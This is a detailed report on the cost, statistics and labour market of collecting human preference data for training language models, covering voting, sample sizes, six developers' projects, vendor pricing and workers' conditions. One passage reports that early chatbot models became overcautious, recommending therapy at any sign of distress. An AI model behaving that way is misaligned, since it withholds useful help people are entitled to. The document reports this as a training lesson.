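Collecting several judgements per item makes more sense when the items are expensive to produce. Suppose evaluators are right 84% of the time and each judgement costs $1. If producing an item costs more than about $1.70, a majority vote of three gives more bits of information per dollar than a single judgement. A pair of short chatbot answers costs far less than that to produce, but a recording of a physical robot or of an AI agent working for hours could cost more.

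A developer can also mix the two approaches. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes spreading a fixed budget unevenly, so that some examples get several labels, others get one and the rest get none.

When people disagree because their tastes differ, majority voting exaggerates the more common preference. If 60% of people prefer brief answers, the majority of three random evaluators will prefer them 65% of the time. A reward model trained on those majority votes would put the score gap between brief and longer answers at 0.61 instead of 0.41, and the exaggeration grows with the number of voters. Training on the share of votes each answer received, as Pref-GUIDE did, avoids this.

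Test data benefit more from voting. Even a perfect reward model will score only 84% if the test labels come from single evaluators who are right 84% of the time, but it would score 93% if they came from majority votes of three such evaluators. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the MultiPref data set, in which four people from a pool of 227 judged every comparison. The researchers trained on one of the four judgements, chosen at random, and tested against the majority vote.

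### Studies with eight people and with fifty

The study of the rating method R4 had eight participants, and GUIDE had 50. Suppose groups of those sizes compared two finished systems, with each person making 50 comparisons. The table shows the smallest win rate each group could detect with 80% power.

| Correlation within a person | 8 people, 400 comparisons | 50 people, 2,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
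| 0 | 57% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 63% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 59% |

At a correlation of 0.05, if the eight people each made 1,000 comparisons instead of 50, their figure would improve only from 63% to 61%. The figures for eight people are also somewhat optimistic, because such a small group gives a poor estimate of how much people differ.

Many of the experiments with agents instead used each person's feedback to train one agent with each method. Each person then provides only one comparison between the methods, however many judgements they made. With eight people, a simple count of how many got the better agent from each method is significant only if all eight got it from the same method. A result of at least seven out of eight, in either direction, would happen by chance about 7% of the time. An experiment of this size would have 80% power only if the new method produced the better agent for about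 97% of people.

With 50 people, 33 have to favour the same method for a simple count to show a statistically significant difference. If one method is better for about 70% of people, this test has roughly 80% power to detect it. Tests that also use the size of each difference can have more power. Still, eight people are enough to confirm only a large and consistent advantage, and finding no difference in such a small study is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

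### Whose views a group represents

Power calculations assume that evaluators are a random sample of the people whose opinions matter, but developers rarely choose them that way. The small team of annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, included some of the paper's authors. A non-random group may be fine for judging whether code works, where skill matters more than background, but it is a weaker basis for deciding what a chatbot should treat as offensive.

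A small group can miss part of the population altogether. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains nobody from a minority of a given size.

| Minority's share of the population | 8 evaluators | 20 evaluators | 50 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 66% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 92% | 82% | 61% |

One or two people from a minority group aren't enough to measure that group's opinion. D3code was designed to compare cultures and has 4,309 evaluators from 21 countries, balanced by gender and age, according to Korn and Welty. That is an average of about 205 per country. If all 205 judged the same comment, the share who found it offensive would have a margin of error of about seven points. Splitting them into six groups by age and gender would leave about 34 people in each, with a margin of about 17 points.

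Adding more evaluators from the same source doesn't correct a skewed sample. Suppose 80% of the evaluators are young and 20% are older, while the system's future users are split evenly between the two groups. Young people prefer chatbot A 60% of the time and older people 30% of the time. A's raw win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, so A appears to win. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the user population, gives 45%. A very large sample with the same skew would make the developer almost certain that A wins, even though users prefer the other chatbot overall.

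Weighting can correct this if the developer knows each evaluator's age group. Each young person counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older person as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted result is the correct 45%, but it depends heavily on the few older evaluators. By a standard approximation, a sample of 1,000 people weighted this way is about as precise as a balanced sample of 640. Weighting by age also assumes that the older people who signed up for the work have the same tastes as those who didn't.

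## What developers have reported about their own data collection

Most of the experiments in earlier sections involved no more than a few dozen people. Language model developers have collected far more feedback, and their own papers are the best evidence of how they did it.

### Six projects

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) covers a chatbot that Anthropic trained to be useful without doing harm, and *Llama 2* (2023) covers Meta's chatbot of the same name. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, a data set for which people checked solutions to maths problems one step at a time. *HelpSteer3-Preference*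 (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) accompanied the release of a set of comparisons that Nvidia had commissioned.

| Project | Evaluators | What they judged | Rounds of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | At least 36 | 64,832 comparisons | Four reward models, each trained on all the data so far |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs for 51,094 prompts | Mostly outputs from models trained only on demonstrations |
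| Anthropic's chatbot, 2022 | About 20 people supplied 80% of the data | About 162,000 comparisons | Three stages, the last with weekly updates |
| Llama 2, 2023 | A growing number, hired through vendors | 1,418,091 comparisons | 14 weekly batches |
| PRM800K, 2023 | Not reported | 1,085,590 labels on single steps | A first phase, then ten rounds |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Over 6,400 | 40,476 comparisons, each judged by 3 to 5 people | No retraining; the outputs came from 17 existing models |

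Stiennon and colleagues don't say how many evaluators they used, but they thank 36 of them by name. Lightman and colleagues describe their data collection without saying how many people worked on it or for how many hours.

Evaluators made more than the 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues reported, because the total leaves out every comparison in which the evaluator expressed only the weakest preference. The InstructGPT total includes rankings for 17,887 prompts, more than a third of the total, that were used to check the reward model rather than train it.

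Stiennon and colleagues report that their training data took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 10,000 hours, each comparison took between 1.9 and 9.3 minutes on average. OpenAI could probably have published a more exact figure for InstructGPT, because a screenshot of the rating page shows a clock with the total time.

### Choosing and training evaluators

The process for the Reddit summaries was a response to disappointing results the year before. Ziegler and colleagues had asked hired evaluators to pick the best of four outputs, and the evaluators' choices matched the researchers' 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would have matched 25% of the time, and the researchers matched each other about 60% of the time.

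Stiennon and colleagues put much more effort into each evaluator:

1. New evaluators went through paid training. For some comparisons, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
2. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. Before each comparison, the evaluator wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without having seen the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story.
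4. About 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement.

The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and discussed disagreements on video calls. On a subset of the comparisons, evaluators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This process took a lot of time from both researchers and evaluators, and the third step must have made every comparison slower.

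For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidate labellers on recognising sensitive content, ranking outputs and writing careful answers to sensitive prompts. It aimed for at least 75% agreement with researchers on the first two. OpenAI also hired a separate group without a screening test. These unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Screening may still have been worthwhile because it selected people who notice harmful content, and labellers can agree with each other while missing the same problems.

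Anthropic checked its evaluators much less. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the chatbot would also be good judges of its answers, so they spot-checked the writing instead of the choices. They hoped that a large and varied data set would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. But if about 20 people made 80% of the 162,000 comparisons, each made about 6,500 on average, and that many judgements from so few people are weak evidence of how everyone else would choose (see the previous section).

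For PRM800K, candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Each round then included 10 to 20 hidden test problems, and Lightman and colleagues removed people whose accuracy fell too far.

Nvidia's project required evaluators of science questions to have a relevant degree, evaluators of code to have worked as software engineers, and evaluators of other languages to be fluent in them. They could search the internet but not use a language model. Each published comparison had three to five judgements, and the 6,400 people made an average of only 19 to 32 of those judgements each.

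### How often evaluators agree

Two data sets from 2026 cover newer kinds of task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of long research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers that differed in how they used information the chatbot had stored about them. Ten of these people judged some of the same pairs again three days later.

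| Task | Who is being compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Evaluators with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Screened evaluators with each other | 73% |
| Anthropic's chatbot | Evaluators with researchers | About 63% |
| Research reports | Experts with each other | 71% |
| Chatbot memory | People with their own earlier choices | 68% |

Three of the five rates are between 71% and 73%, although the tasks and evaluators were very different. As the section on theory showed, we would expect a rate of 73% from evaluators who make independent mistakes and are each right about 84% of the time.

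The last row suggests that some disagreement also comes from people changing their minds, which they sometimes did within three days. They repeated 74% of their first preferences when those were strong, but only 59% when they were slight. With 75 comparisons, the overall rate at which people repeated their choices has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it doesn't show that people agree with themselves less often than with others.

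Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. For the Reddit summaries, it ranged from about 65% for the weakest evaluators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best evaluators on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. In the research reports, experts agreed more about law and science than about art and daily life.

The paper on research reports treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on how well any model can predict their choices, but the real limit is higher. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always predicted the majority choice would match a randomly chosen expert 57.8% + 42.2% × 2/3 = 85.9% of the time.

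Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after removing the scores furthest from the rest. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. Suppose five people score a pair of answers −3, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where a negative number favours the first answer. Nvidia's rule keeps the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 3, so the published data show near-perfect agreement even though two of the five people preferred the first answer. The rule also drops a pair if even the three closest scores are more than two points apart.

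It isn't clear that filtering out less reliable judgements improves training. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence judgements generally made their reward model less accurate, and that dropping people who often disagreed with the others didn't help.

### Many pairs from one ranking

InstructGPT's evaluators ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt to produce comparisons quickly. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of four gives 6 and a ranking of nine gives 36.

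| Outputs ranked | Pairs | Outputs to read if each pair were a separate task | Most information a ranking can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4.6 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 18.5 bits |

Someone who ranks nine outputs reads the prompt once and each output at least once. If they judged the 36 possible pairs as separate tasks, they would read the prompt 36 times and each output eight times.

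The pairs overlap, though, so 36 pairs from a ranking contain at most about half as much information as 36 independent comparisons could. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. One misjudged output can also put up to eight pairs in the wrong order.

This overlap caused the overfitting mentioned in the first section, because the reward model trained on each output up to eight times. OpenAI fixed it by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their penalties. The reward model then scores each output only once, which also saves computation.

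Published totals are not directly comparable when some count pairs derived from rankings and others count pairs that evaluators judged separately. The rankings for InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The upper figure is close to Llama 2's 1.4 million, but Meta's evaluators judged each of their pairs separately.

### A label for every step

Lightman and colleagues collected more detailed feedback. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to maths problems, and evaluators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They marked unclear steps as neutral, such as a valid step that led nowhere. Each solution received an average of 10.7 labels.

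In the first phase, evaluators judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the training data. The researchers then switched to complete solutions and had evaluators stop at the first wrong step.

Marking each step of a solution adds little work if labellers stop at the first mistake, because anyone who judges a whole solution without knowing the answer also has to check it until they find a mistake or reach the end. But a program can check the final answer to most maths problems for almost nothing, so the human labels were expensive by comparison.

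The researchers used both kinds of reward model to choose the best of 100 solutions to recent exam questions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison isn't exact. Step labels also did better in a controlled test with smaller models, though the large reward model supplied those labels instead of people.

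About a quarter of the labels were not used for training, either because they were for test questions or because they came from solutions that the evaluator couldn't finish judging.

### Why developers keep collecting

In four of the six projects, people judged outputs from models that the developer had retrained during the project. The exceptions were PRM800K, for which one fixed model wrote all the solutions, and Nvidia's data set. The reward model for the Reddit summaries had four versions, trained on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. Each new batch included outputs from newer policies. Stiennon and colleagues repeated one kind of comparison in most batches to check whether people's standards were changing, and found no clear change.

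Anthropic's first stage of collection produced 86,000 comparisons of answers from its original model. The second stage added 54,000 comparisons, for which Anthropic usually generated 16 answers and used an early reward model to select the ones to show. The last 22,000 came from policies that Anthropic retrained about once a week for five weeks. Bai and colleagues call this "online" training, although they collected the data periodically and trained new models each time.

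Answers became harder to tell apart as they improved. The final reward model predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy on comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the last.

Meta's batches of human comparisons grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the fourteenth, and more than half of the total came in the last four weeks. Meta was adding evaluators, and the existing ones were getting faster with practice. *Llama 2* explains that the new batches kept the reward model accurate for the latest version of the chat model.

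Llama 2's evaluators also rated how much better the preferred answer was. As the chatbot improved, far more pairs fell into the lowest category, "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of the pairs with a clear winner but only 54.7% of the pairs in the lowest category. The average answer also grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words). Evaluators therefore had to read more for each comparison, and each choice became less informative.

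### How many hours Llama 2 may have taken

Meta's figures on text length allow a rough estimate of the time evaluators spent. For each comparison, an evaluator wrote a prompt and chose between two answers. Prompts averaged 31 tokens and each answer averaged 234, with about 533 tokens of earlier conversation. At 0.75 words per token, the two answers total about 350 words and the earlier conversation about 400.

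The next table assumes that people read 350 words a minute in the fast case and 240 in the others. In the slow case, they also reread the conversation and spend longer checking facts before they choose. The times for writing and choosing are guesses.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | 0.3 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Rereading the conversation | 0 | 0 | 1.7 minutes |
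| Reading two answers | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Choosing and grading | 0.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Total per comparison | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Hours for 1,418,091 comparisons | 35,500 | 70,900 | 141,800 |

The middle estimate is about 35 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, excluding training, quality checks and any work that Meta rejected. All three cases fall within or just below the 1.9 to 9.3 minutes estimated for the Reddit summaries, where people had to write as well as read.

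If each batch took a week to collect and each comparison took three minutes, Meta would have needed about seven people working 40 hours each for the first batch and about 310 for the last. The last batch would have needed about 160 people in the fast case and 620 in the slow case.

Evaluators in more recent projects have to read more. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation and both answers come to about 6,000 characters on average, compared with 3,700 in Nvidia's previous set. At six characters per word, reading them takes about four minutes instead of two and a half, and the evaluator then has to explain the choice in a sentence or two. Two research reports of 3,000 words each would take 25 minutes to read. Evaluating an AI agent's work could take longer still if the evaluator has to run the code or retrace the agent's steps.

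### Would fewer judgements have been enough?

Records like these show how developers worked and on what scale, but they rarely show what would have happened with less data, because developers seldom train a second model on a smaller dataset for comparison. A successful chatbot trained on 1.4 million comparisons might have done as well with fewer.

Stiennon and colleagues come closest to an answer. They trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, the last 32,000 comparisons, which took half of those thousands of hours, raised accuracy by about one point, and using an eighth of the data would have lowered it by a little over three. They don't report how much worse the summaries would have been, and as an earlier section explained, a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor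 of how well the policy trained with it performs.

Meta found that its reward models were still improving with more data and took this as a reason to collect more. The accuracy figures can't show whether the improvement was worth the price.

Anthropic ran a controlled test of the kind of data rather than the amount. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Evaluators clearly preferred the second policy. This suggests that judgements are more useful when they compare better answers. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, since a third of the mixed data came from the second stage. Bai and colleagues also believe their evaluators probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

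The way Anthropic framed the task made some of its comparisons less useful. To find weaknesses, evaluators tried to provoke the chatbot into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two. The 44,000 comparisons contained little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request, and early models became overcautious, recommending therapy at any sign of distress. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have solved this, so Bai and colleagues planned to have evaluators choose the best answer instead.

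Lightman and colleagues considered it too expensive to test their data collection choices with people, so they tested one in simulation, using the large reward model in place of human evaluators. Choosing wrong solutions that looked convincing was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. They had also retrained the reward model before each of the ten rounds of human labeling so that it could pick better solutions to label. Similar retraining in the simulation was unstable and brought no improvement, so they have no direct evidence that it helped with people.

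### What developers disclose now

Meta has become less specific about how much human feedback it collects. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) contrasts the 1.4 million comparisons reported for Llama 2 with vaguer statements about later models. For Llama 3, Meta said it had improved the quantity and quality of its data, and that models had generated most of the training data. For Llama 4, it mentioned using language models to help select good prompts and answers.

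*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected human comparisons of answers about images. Evaluators used a seven-point scale, and each week Meta updated the set of models whose answers they compared. Evaluators could also correct mistakes in the better answer. Meta left this optional because corrections improve quality but reduce the number of comparisons people can make.

The open data sets from 2026 are much smaller than Meta's but include details that help estimate costs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, reports that the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other problems. The remaining 821 came from 87 people.

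Researchers need each person's judgements, not just totals, to tell whether different evaluators would have produced different data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used the MultiPref data set, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, but their judgements put six language models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the order 86% of the time.

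A developer could save money by using crowdworkers to rank a few very different models, but using them to judge individual pairs might change what a reward model learns. Few public data sets can be used to check this, because most don't keep several people's separate judgements of the same pair. In PRISM, another human preference data set, only one person judged each conversation.

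## Prices, pay and spending in the market for human feedback

Developers sometimes publish how many judgements they bought but almost never what they paid. Evidence about prices comes from job adverts, the finances of data companies, interviews with workers, and people who have bought data.

### Buying judgements from a vendor

Developers usually buy from a vendor, a company that recruits evaluators and manages their work. Lambert describes a typical purchase:

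1. The developer finds a vendor with spare capacity. Vendors favour big budgets and well-known customers, so a small newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win the customer over.
2. The two sides agree on detailed written instructions, including what to do in awkward cases.
3. The developer reserves the evaluators' time. Maths and coding experts need booking weeks ahead.
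4. The vendor delivers a batch every week. The developer checks it, trains on it and tells the vendor what to change.

A fairly small contract of this kind costs about $500,000 over six weeks, or $83,000 a week. After the early calibration, the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the developer's training software isn't ready by then, the batches keep coming, and people may be comparing answers from a model the team has lost confidence in. Postponing is difficult because the vendor has already planned its workers' next assignments.

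If the developer keeps half of the data that arrives in the first two weeks and 90% of the rest, it keeps 77% overall, so each usable judgement costs 30% more than the contract price. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of doing business. This is an insider's impression, and no developer has published figures to check it against.

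Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from openly releasing what it makes with the data, which may be one reason so few large preference data sets are public.

### Advertised rates

In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These are rates for scarce specialists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers more of the market, using adverts from recruiting platforms. On 4 December 2026, it included 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields.

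| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Some of the spread in pay comes from hiring in different countries. In AITraining.jobs's combined category for law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform worldwide offers 25 times as much as the worst-paying. Among roles open to US residents, the ratio falls to 12.5, with $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For the typical kind of work open to US residents, the ratio is 4.35.

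Even within one country and field, the platforms may be advertising different jobs. A platform recruiting surgeons will have higher median pay than one recruiting people to check medical billing codes, so a developer can't assume that the cheaper platform supplies the same work.

Advertised rates also don't show how much workers earn, because adverts leave out how many hours of work there will be, whether the platform ever fills the role, and whether workers will be paid for every hour. Labelbox, another vendor, said in 2025 that about 20% of its contractors earned over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120, according to ForkLog.

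Mercor, a data company founded in 2023, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, or $930 a week, which is roughly ten hours' work at $90 an hour. Hours vary widely, with some Mercor contractors logging ten a week and others 40 or more, according to Fortune (2026).

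### What the developer pays and what the worker gets

The best evidence on vendors' finances comes from documents that Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein of The Information described in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026). Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from developers of large general-purpose models. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

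Some published figures for Mercor are much larger. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. Annualised revenue usually means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. On that basis, Mercor took in about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $102 million a month in the first half of the year. For a fast-growing company, annualised revenue can be far higher than what customers have spent in any actual year.

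About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's report by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The summary also gives Mercor's gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work. It was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, these margins imply the following prices:

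| Gross margin | Developer pays for each $1 the worker gets | Developer's price for an expert who gets $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (2025) | $1.37 | $123 |
| 33% (second quarter of 2026) | $1.49 | $134 |
| 46% (forecast for 2027) | $1.85 | $167 |
| 56% (forecast for 2030) | $2.27 | $205 |

Mercor also pays for recruitment, managers and software out of the difference, so not all of it is profit. Part of the forecast rise comes from a planned change in what Mercor sells, so the later rows may cover a different kind of work.

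The daily payments in the New York Times report are a rough check on the two-thirds share. The newspaper's August figure of $4 million a day comes to $1.46 billion a year. This falls between two thirds of Sacra's annualised revenue figures for June ($1.33 billion) and October ($2 billion).

Scale AI, an older and broader data company, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Zhu and Kang in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Other vendors may keep a larger or smaller share of their revenue than Mercor, and Mercor's margin does not indicate the prices of a company that relies on generalists in low-wage countries.

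### From quick comparisons to tasks that take hours

Early chatbots learned largely from people picking or scoring answers, which made them good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for much professional work. Software was an exception, because a program can test whether code runs. Other professions have no such test, so AI companies now pay professionals to write them. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

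The central product is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a memo about ending a lease, a lawyer might give three points for stating the correct notice period and two for citing the right clause, and subtract four for an invented court case. A project can involve several kinds of work:

- writing a request that the current model gets wrong
- writing the ideal answer to it
- explaining each step that leads to that answer
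- writing the rubric, or checking one that somebody else wrote
- grading the model's answers against the rubric

For some much larger projects, Mercor has had teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers invent a company and produce a hundred or more of its emails, presentations and financial forecasts. A second team then used those files to set problems for a model working inside the imaginary company. One worker recalled working on the files for 16 hours a day, several days in a row.

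Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. Their hourly rates are higher, but the length of a task affects its cost even more. The next table uses illustrative times and pay, and assumes the developer pays $1.50 for every dollar the worker gets.

| Task | Time | Worker's pay per hour | Cost to the developer | Number for $500,000 |
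|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generalist compares two short answers | 2 minutes | $20 | $1 | 500,000 |
| An expert compares two long answers | 10 minutes | $90 | $22.50 | 22,200 |
| An expert writes a request, an ideal answer and a rubric | 3.5 hours | $90 | $473 | 1,060 |
| The same, with more time | 8 hours | $90 | $1,080 | 460 |

The expert's eight-hour task costs 1,080 times as much as the generalist's comparison. The higher hourly rate accounts for a factor of 4.5, and the extra time for a factor of 240.

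A $1,080 rubric costs about a thousand times as much as a $1 comparison, but it can grade any number of answers to the same request, while a comparison settles one choice between two answers. If a language model applies the rubric to 1,000 answers, the human work costs about $1.08 per graded answer. However, any mistake in the rubric affects all 1,000 grades, and nobody has checked whether the model applied the criteria as the expert intended. Each rubric also covers only one request, so $500,000 buys rubrics for somewhere between 460 and 1,060 requests. The same money buys half a million quick comparisons, each of which could concern a different request.

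### Unpaid time, monitoring and cancellations

Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that, as projects went on, Mercor demanded more, allowed less time and paid less. One worker, called Katya in the article, lost her first project a few days after starting it. On a later, almost identical project, she also had to find requests the model couldn't handle, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

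Mercor tracked the working hours of another contractor, a television writer called Chris, with software called Insightful. It recorded everything he did on his computer, and time it classed as unproductive could be deducted from his pay. He saw people disappear from projects after admitting they had gone over the time limit. So he read instructions with the timer off, and when a task ran over, he stopped the timer and kept working unpaid.

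A retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If she had still needed eight hours but recorded only three and a half, a nominal rate of $90 an hour would have come to about $39. Instead, she turned off Insightful, the time-tracking software, and used chatbots to help write the requests. She then asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written.

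Time limits and recorded hours can make a task look quicker than it is, so estimates of minutes per judgement, and cost figures based on them, may be too low. Developers may also be paying for human expertise but receiving a chatbot's work, even though vendors strictly forbid workers from using chatbots.

Data companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating, by which they mean the use of AI. Between February and April 2026, companies hired and dismissed Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpted, on seven projects across four platforms, always abruptly. Replying to Fowler about cancellations, Mercor said it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change." Other companies gave roughly the same reply.

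The people who spoke to Dzieza aren't a random sample, and workers with complaints may be more willing to talk, though several said they had enjoyed their first projects and found the pay good. The interviews aren't enough to estimate what share of hours goes unpaid or how often projects end early. But a survey run by the vendors might have the opposite bias, because most of the workers asked for pseudonyms for fear of retaliation, and their contracts limit what they may say about the work.

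### What the revenue pays for

Nobody has good statistics for the whole market. Investors and industry insiders roughly estimate that over $10 billion a year is spent on training data, mostly by about five companies, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine*. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates about $7 billion a year across all vendors, excluding work that AI companies do themselves.

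Neither figure estimates spending on human feedback, if that means judgements about what a system did. A single Mercor project can include an ideal answer (a demonstration), a rubric that sets the standard for later judgements, and a set of grades (judgements), and the customer may pay for all of them together. If the developer uses the finished tasks to test a model instead of training it, the spending is on evaluation. Vendors don't always see whether customers use the tasks for training or evaluation.

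Vendors are also widening what they offer. When Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, its chief executive described a business that sells data to AI developers and also evaluates and further trains models for ordinary companies (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing have also begun to build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software in which a model practises tasks. Building them takes a lot of ordinary programming, such as copying existing websites.

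The $559 million that model developers paid Mercor in the first half of 2026 is therefore an upper limit on what they spent on feedback there. Feedback could account for most of that amount or only a small part. Company revenue figures don't separate feedback from other work, though a developer's internal accounts might.

### Human data compared with computing

Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 human data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They added up revenue estimates for the major data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They divided the total by the reported computing cost of training top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

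The first total includes everything the vendors sold, to any customer and for any purpose, while the second includes only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang note in a footnote. Denain and Wu, also of Epoch AI, point out that the final run is the last step in development. Before it, a company pays for computing to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that it never releases.

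Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the growth in data costs largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue. But Mercor can't have caused such a rise in the market total, because $100 million is small compared with Scale AI's $870 million. The 88-fold figure is more likely some kind of average of the companies' growth rates.

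Zhu and Kang then look at two models whose developers published the computing cost and the amount of data. For both, they assume that each example would cost $100 if a person made it.

| Model | Examples | Data at $100 each | Computing | Ratio | Price per example at which data and computing cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 | $0.60 |

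The price in the last column is low enough that the conclusion would hold even if the $100 were far off, as Zhu and Kang point out. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that people made the examples. A model or an existing website can supply a maths problem with a known answer for far less than $100, and MiniMax doesn't report what it spent on labelling. The computing figures also leave out earlier work, such as training the language model that SkyRL-SQL started from, which must have cost more than $360.

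By contrast, later figures for individual companies suggest that data costs less than training. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025, according to ForkLog. This was about a ninth of the more than $9 billion it expected to spend on training models that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. It was also about 5% of OpenAI's total research and development spending for 2025, which TechSpot put at $19.18 billion. The $1 billion was a planned figure, and some of it was for software, so the share spent on human work was probably even smaller.

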